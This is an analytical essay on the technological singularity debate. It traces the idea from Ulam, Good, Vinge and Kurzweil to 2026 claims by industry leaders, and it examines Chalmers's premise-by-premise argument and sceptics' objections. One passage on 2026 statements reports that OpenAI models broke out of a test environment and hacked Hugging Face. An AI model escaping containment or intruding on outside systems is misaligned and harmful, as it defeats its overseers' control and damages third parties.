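# The technological singularity debate and how sceptics weigh its claims

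## The idea of a technological singularity and the terms needed to discuss it

A technological singularity is a supposed break in human history that runaway technological growth, usually in machine intelligence, would cause. In the most common version, it begins when artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems than people can. Those systems then build even better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this process speeds up and soon leaves human ability far behind, it is called an intelligence explosion. The result would be a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, Chalmers observed that people now often use "singularity" to mean just the intelligence explosion.

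People have argued since the 1960s about whether a technological singularity will happen. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that it was already happening, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Altman also described the change as one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a break in history. The word evidently has more than one meaning, and those meanings come from a handful of texts.

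### Four texts

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, 1/x grows from 1 to 10 to 100, and it keeps growing without limit as x approaches zero. Ulam (1958), a mathematician, applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, a memorial to the Hungarian-American mathematician he had known for 25 years. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea only one sentence, with no date, no mechanism and no mention of thinking machines. He was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Ulam also reported that von Neumann's forecasts before and during the Second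 World War had mostly come true, but that he then thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the war, and none came.

Good (1965), a British statistician, proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

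Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was closer to right in expecting the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. The paper is famous for its argument about ultraintelligent machines, but Good gave them only about four of its roughly fifty pages and spent most of the rest on memory, meaning and the workings of the brain.

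Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Ulam's term with Good's mechanism. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

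Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that rapid progress without it would yield only a glut of technical riches. He chose the word "singularity" because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For Vinge, the singularity is partly a break in our ability to predict, which limits how much detail anyone can sensibly forecast about what comes after it.

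He also described what would happen if he were wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than their colleagues believed, in which case the computers of the early 1990s might fall short of a brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work needed for further improvement. Machines would be very powerful but would never "wake up".

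Kurzweil (2005), an inventor, brought the idea to a large readership in *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Self-improving machines are part of his account, but they continue an acceleration that he thinks began long before computers and follows what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He also expects people to merge with their machines, whereas Good wrote of machines that would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge had allowed for both outcomes, and thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces would very likely be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045 and said that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year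 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He kept the date in his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil was less careful with his predecessors. He printed Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words and read it as an observation that progress is exponential, though Ulam mentioned only acceleration. He also quoted Good's conclusion about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile. A reader who learned of the idea from Kurzweil would think the four men agreed more than they did.

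### How literal the mathematics is

Kurzweil was explicit that nothing in his singularity becomes infinite. Growth rates stay finite and only look like a rupture to people who cannot keep up. Exponential growth implies this, because the quantity doubles in a fixed time and has a finite value at every date. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

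*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the strict sense and defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Hutter, a computer scientist, repeats an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky for how one could arise. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI systems with human ability take over the research. After two years their speed doubles. They now do two years of work in one year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, adds up to four years, which contain infinitely many doublings.

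Real machines could not follow the formula to its end. Hutter thought the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but he added that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that even a process stopping there would change the world beyond recognition. Engineering difficulties might end the process much sooner. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks, which are steps, such as building a chip factory, that nobody can speed up and that therefore limit the speed of the whole process. It also assumes that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, does not fall as the easy improvements run out.

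### Where uploading comes in

Mind uploading means transferring or copying a person's mind to a computer. The usual proposal is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Building one would require a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections, and probably much more.

Some writers see uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, as a route to superintelligence. Hutter listed uploading a brain and then improving it among the major paths to a singularity. Its appeal is that engineers could copy a working intelligence instead of inventing one. The copy's owners could also move it to faster hardware and duplicate it at will, which no one can do with a brain. An emulation running a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and a thousand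 copies of a good AI researcher would make a formidable research team. Speed alone may not be enough, however. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

Advocates also promise that the singularity will bring uploading. Kurzweil described billions of robots the size of blood cells that would scan a brain from inside its capillaries. People could then back up the information and run the mind again on something much faster than neurons. In the book, Kurzweil wrote that "our mortality will be in our own hands", but distinguished living as long as one wants from living forever.

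A brain copy that does good research would be a route to superintelligence whether or not it is conscious or the same person as the original. Someone who uploads to escape death needs the copy to be both. Good's machine does not depend on uploading, so proof that nobody can copy a brain would end Kurzweil's hope of backing up the mind without affecting Good's argument.

### Belief and doubt

Speculation is proposing a claim for examination without enough evidence to accept it. Good used the word in his title, and speculation is legitimate as long as it is labelled as such. Scepticism is withholding or lowering belief until the evidence is strong enough, which is different from asserting that a claim is false.

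Kurzweil thought that scientists are too sceptical because of their training, and wrote that they rarely speculate beyond the current generation of research. His example was the biochemists who in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could transcribe all of it in fifteen years. They were wrong, but Good's prediction about the twentieth century was wrong too, and we cannot judge from two examples how often doubters are right.

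A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, and a prior is their credence before they take a given piece of evidence into account. Suppose someone has a prior of 10% that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2045, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see an experimental result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. A prior of 0% or 100% stays the same whatever the likelihood ratio. According to Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, so that evidence could in principle change his mind.

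Some sceptics of the singularity say that the claim is false. Vinge mentioned Roger Penrose and John Searle as critics who had argued against the practicality of thinking machines, and Hutter's remark about physics comes close to denying the strictly infinite version. Sceptics who deny the claim need evidence as much as its supporters do. They could show, for example, that a physical limit rules it out or that a premise of Good's argument is false.

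A more modest sceptic says that the claim may be true but is unsupported, because its advocates have not shown enough to justify their confidence. This sceptic's credence stays near the prior and should change when good measurements arrive. Someone who keeps calling the claim unsupported regardless of the measurements is in effect treating it as false.

The remaining complaint is that the claim is too vague to assess. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, makes this complaint about the date of 2045. AI Impacts found it unclear why, if the singularity is a particular event, it should arrive when hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, or why the developments Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not already amount to a profound and disruptive transformation. More data cannot answer this objection,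 because advocates first have to say what would count as the event happening or failing to happen. Sceptics who call the singularity meaningless also cannot put its probability at 1%, because a probability has to be the probability of something definite.

### Why the question is hard to settle

No machine has ever set off an intelligence explosion, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind. The nearest thing to data may be the history of economic growth. Hutter cited estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every fifteen years or so since the Industrial Revolution. These two accelerations are weak evidence that a third will follow, and neither involved machines that improve themselves.

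Experiments can test only parts of the process. Researchers can time programmers with and without AI tools, or check whether a model of a small nervous system behaves like the animal it came from. They cannot run the whole sequence to see where it ends, so conclusions about the whole require further argument.

Many of the best-informed speakers also have a stake in the answer. Kurzweil is a Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google, and Altman and Clark lead companies that sell AI. People who hope to be uploaded have a personal reason to want an early date. Critics who have spent years dismissing the idea have reputations to protect. These interests are a reason not to treat their confidence as evidence, though they don't make any of them wrong.

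The question can still be examined in parts. The first step is to state the claim precisely enough for evidence to bear on it, and the second is to go through the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise. That argument depends on an assumption about growth, so examining it requires a model of self-improvement and close scrutiny of forecasts drawn from trend lines. Measurements can then show whether AI already speeds up its own development. Uploading needs separate treatment, starting with whether anyone could copy a brain into a computer and then whether the copy would be the same person. The speakers' records and interests come after the arguments because they matter most where the arguments cannot settle the question. The conduct of the debate comes next, and the last step is to set a probability and decide what to do with it. Sceptical claims have to pass the same tests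 throughout.

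## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

By 2009 critics had raised many objections to the singularity, but it was hard to tell whether they succeeded because nobody had settled what the term meant. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, Eden (2016) recalled that accounts disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an improved human being. But he found that every careful account included superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

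### The parts of a singularity claim

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses a version that Eden and colleagues had worked out earlier. An advocate of the singularity names a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. This version is more useful for testing because it leaves the quantity open, so the advocate has to choose one.

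Advocates have chosen different quantities. Good wrote about intelligence, Kurzweil plotted the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and Hanson looked at economic growth. The physicist Eric Chaisson used energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, which let him compare galaxies, animals and aeroplanes. Evidence about one quantity is not automatically evidence about another. Computing could become a thousand times cheaper without any machine becoming a thousand times more intelligent, and it is unclear what such an increase in intelligence would mean.

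"Accelerating growth" is ambiguous too. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in equal periods, the amount added keeps rising but the percentage growth stays the same. Thorstad points out that a growth rate usually means the percentage, and by that standard exponential growth does not accelerate. After a one-off jump from 3% to 20% annual growth, an economy would grow much faster, but its growth would no longer be accelerating. Thorstad adds that the singularity hypothesis requires rapid growth to last while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, so a short burst is not enough.

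Some advocates use "discontinuity" to describe the size of the change. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at a machine two to three orders of magnitude above human intelligence, and Chalmers, who considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Others mean the loss of foresight that Vinge described. Eden compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no outsider can see. A loss of foresight is hard to test because long-range forecasts have always been poor. An advocate would have to show that forecasts were getting worse, for instance that good forecasters did worse each year on questions about the following two years.

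One can accept some parts of the claim and reject others. According to Eden, Chaisson accepted acceleration and expected superintelligence, but denied the discontinuity. Chaisson saw no reason to think this step more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

Eden also separates the machine version of the singularity from one in which enhanced humans become superintelligent. Writers often present the machine version as a threat to human existence, and the enhanced-human version as the end of disease and ageing. The evidence for them also differs. An AI system that writes excellent software is some evidence for the machine version, but it has little bearing on whether brain implants will make anyone cleverer. Hutter suspected that enhancement through interfaces would not last as a separate route, because the artificial part of an enhanced mind could keep growing and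 the biological part could not, until the brain became superfluous. Even so, someone who predicts "superintelligence by 2045" without saying which version they mean should acknowledge that either one would make the prediction true.

### Whether intelligence can be the quantity

Most singularity claims are about intelligence. To say that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person, we need a scale on which ratios mean something. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. IQ scores have the same problem, and Eden thinks they would become meaningless for a superintelligence anyway. Thorstad is prepared to assume for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he asks what notion of intelligence could make it true that AI systems became thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty years.

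Hutter took the problem of defining intelligence more seriously than most people who expect a singularity. He knew of more than seventy definitions and used one he had developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula scores every agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, has the highest score. If intelligence has a maximum, it cannot grow without limit, which at face value rules out an explosion.

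Hutter then used chess to show how much depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and programs improve steadily towards it, there is no explosion. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, a program at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.99 gets 100, and one at 0.999 gets 1,000. The new score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection, though the programs play the same as before. Hutter found the original scale more plausible. He also allowed that a tiny lead on a bounded scale might decide who survives or holds power, so an upper limit on the score would not make superintelligence harmless.

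Computing speed has a natural scale, but Hutter argued that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran faster at the same rate, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Outsiders would soon be unable to follow events inside and might see only noise. Hutter concluded that even a real intelligence explosion might be unobservable, which would make it very hard to test for one.

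François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a definition closer to something we can measure. As Thorstad reports, it defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent. Chollet also suggested a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Counting examples gives us meaningful ratios, but it also limits how far the quantity can grow, because people learn some things from three examples and no machine can learn them from a thousandth of that number.

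Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison altogether. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They are right that such a mixed record gives no overall ranking until someone decides how much each task matters. But a machine that did better than the best people at every task would rank above them however we weighted the tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets this standard by definition, so the objection does not affect his argument. It does count against claims that today's uneven systems have reached 80% or 200% of human intelligence.

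Chalmers had a different reply, which Hutter summarises. Many cognitive capacities go along with intelligence, and if those can explode, we do not need to define intelligence itself. Thorstad accepts that a reformulation along these lines may be possible. The capacity that matters most for Good's argument is skill at building AI systems, which we can measure without IQ, for example by the time taken to produce a better model. This makes the claim narrower, however. A machine could be superb at AI research and poor at politics or biology, so the advocate has to explain how progress in AI research would cause a break in human history.

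### The proposal to drop the concept

A more drastic response is to give up on the concept of a singularity. The argument is that the word has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense, and that each is a problem for the advocate. Taken literally, a singularity is a mathematical infinity. Formulas give one for the density at the centre of a black hole and for the speed of water directly over a drain, but nature probably contains none. Taken metaphorically, it is a drastic transformation that advocates expect because technology has been improving exponentially. But the same data also fit an S-shaped curve that will level off, so they don't favour the advocates' prediction. If the word has no sense, neither does the prediction that a singularity is near.

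The trilemma's objection to the literal sense is fair against anyone who predicts infinite intelligence, but few people do. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, points out that even Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy with black holes. The drain is also an odd example, because water near it does spin faster, as the formula predicts, even though the formula is wrong about the centre. Similarly, a growth formula that gives infinity in 2040 could be wrong about that year but right that the 2030s will be very unusual. Defenders of the trilemma would answer, correctly it seems, that an advocate who says this has moved to the metaphorical sense.

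However, their objection to the metaphorical sense is about evidence, and a claim can be meaningful long before anyone has good evidence for it. If both curves fit the data so far, we should be unsure which is right, but the curves diverge in later years, so we can find out by waiting. The objection also assumes that the case for a singularity rests on a trend, whereas Good's argument was about what an ultraintelligent machine could do. Even if progress levels off, it might do so far above human ability.

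The remaining possibility, that the word has no sense, is the only one that would justify dropping the concept. It applies to speakers who cannot describe any future in which they would admit they were wrong, but the obvious remedy is to ask them what they mean. Defenders of the trilemma accept that machines might one day exceed human intelligence whether or not anyone uses the word, and people would still want to know when. Their argument is a good reason to state the claim without the word "singularity".

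### What people meant by "in the singularity"

In 2026 several speakers made claims about the singularity without stating them in a way that evidence could bear on. In January Elon Musk posted that we had entered the singularity, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an audience that humanity was at the foothills of the singularity. On 25 July Altman said on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

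Altman did not define the singularity, and journalists supplied different definitions. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined it as the point at which technology can improve itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and The Week as the point at which humans can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. A reader could accept one of these and reject another, since AI that helps engineers write code may speed up AI development while people can still keep up with it.

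Altman's meaning is clearer in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy. He also said that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that living through it would probably feel manageable (quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*). Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow takeoff, where takeoff means the moment when AI begins to improve itself. So Altman asserts the growth but largely gives up the discontinuity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) raises a problem with this version in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observing that people could treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

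Musk's standard was lower still. Axios quotes him as saying that "AI is already superhuman at many things" alongside a statement that we are in the singularity, which suggests he meant the first as a reason for the second. Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s, so without a list of the abilities that count, nobody can say when Musk's singularity began.

In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis said that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". This does not fit well with his image of foothills, which suggests that the mountain is still ahead. He was more exact about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* describes his "Einstein test",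 in which a model with no knowledge from after 1901 would have to make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905. This threshold is definite but hard to check, because someone would have to train the model from scratch on text with no trace of later physics.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus sensibly tried several definitions. He considered technology beyond human control, people merging with AI, the loss of foresight and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and answered no to all of them. He argued that humans still have control because we can switch the systems off and because people at OpenAI launched the test that led to the hack. To test Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and counted at most two that current AI can do. The count is his own, so it would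 carry more weight if Brundage agreed with it. Marcus also cited companies that are rehiring staff after boasting about AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already replace most workers, but AI could still be speeding up its own development.

Riemer and Peter start from Vinge's definition in an article for the University of Sydney (2026). They attribute the Hugging Face hack to a security failure at OpenAI rather than an emerging superintelligence, which is a reasonable explanation of one incident. But in the article's title, experts say that we are "not yet" in the singularity. This is hard to reconcile with Riemer and Peter's view that humans and machines cannot be ranked on a common scale of intelligence. If it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, then Vinge's threshold is undefined, and later developments cannot show whether it has been crossed.

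Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length about superintelligence, used "singularity" to mean a point of no return. The Week reports that he compared crossing it to an astronaut gliding over the event horizon of a black hole and finding that everything still seems the same. On this definition, we might already be in the singularity without knowing it, and Hutter had made a similar remark in 2012. Bostrom was much more specific about the technology. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems lack continual learning, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

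Altman's "larval version" and Bostrom's "first stirrings" are nearly the same description, but Altman announced the singularity and Bostrom did not. Much of the disagreement was about the word "singularity". Axios gave the most useful summary of the facts, reporting that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

### A singularity claim in three statements

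Axios' list suggests a way of turning the claim into something that could fail. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes the decisive event as the arrival of an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, and we can say what people would have to stop doing for that to be true. For acceleration, one available measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. World economic output is a rough measure of the discontinuity. An advocate of the machine version might then commit to these statements:

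1. By the end of 2030, an AI system will develop a successor that beats it on tests chosen beforehand, and independent auditors will confirm that no person set the research goals, wrote the code or validated the results.
2. Between January 2027 and the end of 2032, the best AI system's time horizon at 80% success will double at least four times, and the fourth doubling will take no more than half as long as the first.
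3. By the end of 2045, world economic output will have doubled within a period of four years, compared with the fifteen or so that Hanson estimated for the industrial era.

The year 2030 comes from Vinge and 2045 from Kurzweil. Other advocates may choose different years, as long as they do so before the results are known.

Somebody could accept the first two statements and deny that output will ever grow so fast, which is roughly the position a believer in a gentle singularity should take. The measures also have faults. Time horizons can be inflated in the same way as the chess scale in Hutter's example, because a system that never failed at a task of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even if it were only slightly better than one that failed occasionally. Economic output cannot be inflated in that way, but it would not register a discontinuity in which machines took power and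 the economy stagnated. Thorstad would add that he is attacking a stronger claim than the economic one, so one fast doubling would not prove him wrong about machines a thousand times more intelligent than people.

An advocate of the enhanced-human version needs a separate claim, such as that by 2045 people with brain implants will solve research problems that neither the best unaided scientists nor the best AI systems working alone can solve. The comparison with AI alone is necessary because the success could otherwise be due entirely to the implant.

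If all of these dates pass without a singularity, the advocate can still say that it will happen eventually. No observation could refute that, so the claim has to include a date.

### The same treatment for a sceptical claim

Sceptics often say that language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a dead end. This claim is ambiguous, though it sounds more definite than "we are in the singularity". It could mean that the models will soon stop improving, that they will improve without ever matching people, or that some future superintelligence will work on other principles. The last could be true even if language models transform the world first. Marcus's prediction that superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade is easier to test because it has a date, and his ten tasks could serve as the threshold.

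There is also the question of what counts as a language model. Current systems add search, software tools and further training to the original text predictor. If such a system succeeds, a sceptic can credit the additions, and if it fails, an enthusiast can say that it needed more of them. It would be fairest to count any system whose largest component is a neural network that its developers first trained to predict text. A sceptic who accepts this could commit to the following:

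1. Between January 2027 and January 2030, the time horizon of the best such system at 80% success will grow less than fourfold.
2. Before 2031, no such system will improve as much over its first three months in an unfamiliar job as the median human recruit does, when graders compare early and late work without knowing who did it.

The statement about recruits makes Bostrom's complaint about continual learning testable. It is the more interesting of the two statements because a system could have a very long time horizon and still learn nothing from its work. If time horizons grow eightfold by 2030, the sceptic will have been wrong about a plateau, even if no language model has become superintelligent by then. A sceptic who then replied that "dead end" only ever meant a lack of real understanding would be changing the claim after it had failed, just like someone who calls the singularity an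 era after the predicted event has failed to occur.

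## Laying out the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise

We can check a dated claim against events, but we need a separate argument to expect it to come true. The main argument for expecting an intelligence explosion is Good's. In 2010 Chalmers restated it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. This only partly worked. A journal published 26 responses. Chalmers counted about seven as wholehearted rejections, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail.

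### Three premises and a qualification

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. IEET, a technology think tank, published a complaint that he refused to define these terms in a talk, but the paper does define them. The argument is short:

1. There will be AI before long.
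2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If AI+ systems tried to build better successors and failed because the problem was too hard, for example, that would not count as a defeater.

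The argument's dates are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still think Kurzweil's date of 2045 is absurd.

### Whether machines can reach the human level

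Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out that intelligent beings always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it does so on one planet in a trillion. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce.

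Several philosophers have denied that a machine could match human intelligence. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require a computer in the ordinary sense. If thought depends on an unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build that process into a machine. Searle and Ned Block say that even a perfect emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, since a machine that designs better machines would transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

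Dreyfus had a narrower target than this summary suggests. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI. One used logic and treated both minds and computers as devices that manipulate symbols by following rules. The other used statistics and took the brain as its model. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows such rules, but Chalmers notes that he allowed it might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a neural network. The success of today's leading systems, which are neural networks, leaves his criticism of rules intact, though it counts against any broader claim about what computers cannot do. *AI prediction case study 2* examines Dreyfus's early attack on the field and concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be correct. The same advice now applies to people who are sure that neural networks will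 never reach the human level.

Results from 2025 and 2026 have made that position harder to defend. Chollet designed the first version of his benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, as the simplest possible test of whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. In a post quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, he wrote that failing it shows a near-total inability to adapt. In July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Because the test is so simple, this score refutes the claim that machines cannot adapt at all, but doesn't show that they adapt as well as people do. It also doesn't answer Bostrom's complaint that current systems lack continual learning, or Searle's objection, which no test score could affect.

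### From the human level to beyond it

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the sex does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, since emulating an average brain more accurately still produces an average mind.

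The argument Chalmers came to rely on for human-level AI leaves a gap between the premises, because it describes a method that does not, by itself, lead beyond the human level. He answers that emulated researchers running on fast hardware would help find an extendible method. Machine learning, the method used to build today's leading systems, looks extendible from the start because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

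Chalmers thought that such improvements would probably follow soon after human-level AI. Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked why they should in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years, so his six objections are to a runaway process, not to superhuman intelligence itself. He thought one of the strongest was that people confuse skill at a task with the ability to improve that skill. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made machines much better at recognising speech, but a speech recogniser cannot improve deep learning. People had made all the improvements to the algorithms. Humans, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning.

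Walsh's description was fair in 2017, but recent results have weakened this objection more than his other five. Learning algorithms are software, so a language model that gets better at writing software also gets better at some of the work of improving models. This is roughly what Altman meant by "larval" self-improvement. However, people still choose the research goals and validate the results, as Axios reported, and those tasks may be closer to what Walsh had in mind.

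Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point when it is only one part of a spectrum that begins with cockroaches. Part of the answer is that the relevant threshold is the skill of the people who design AI, because a machine beyond it can do something they could not. But Walsh is right that nothing guarantees such a machine can do enough to start a runaway process, so the argument needs a third premise.

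### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise by mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator by an amount δ. AI₁ is also a better designer than its creator, so it can create AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. If δ is a 10% increase, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process.

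Every step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, the sequence can go on for ever and still produce only a limited gain. In Chalmers's example, infinitely many improvements of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to only about 21%. Walsh makes the same objection with a system whose gains halve each time and whose intelligence never more than doubles.

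Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, had raised a version of this objection in one of the 26 responses. Chalmers answered that each generation in his sequence exceeds the last by at least δ by definition. But the definition doesn't guarantee that such a generation will exist, and he accepted that a critic could question whether it would. He was mildly disappointed that none of the respondents had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his arguments depended largely on it.

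Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was thin. He wrote that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average human, relatively speaking, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from a time when the easy discoveries in computing were still available. Sceptics can agree that the thesis held then while denying that it will hold through many generations of self-improvement. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had long ago called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, which Dreyfus compared to thinking that someone who climbs a hill and keeps going will reach the sky.

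Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines. If so, more intelligence did not bring proportionately more design ability even at the point Chalmers chose.

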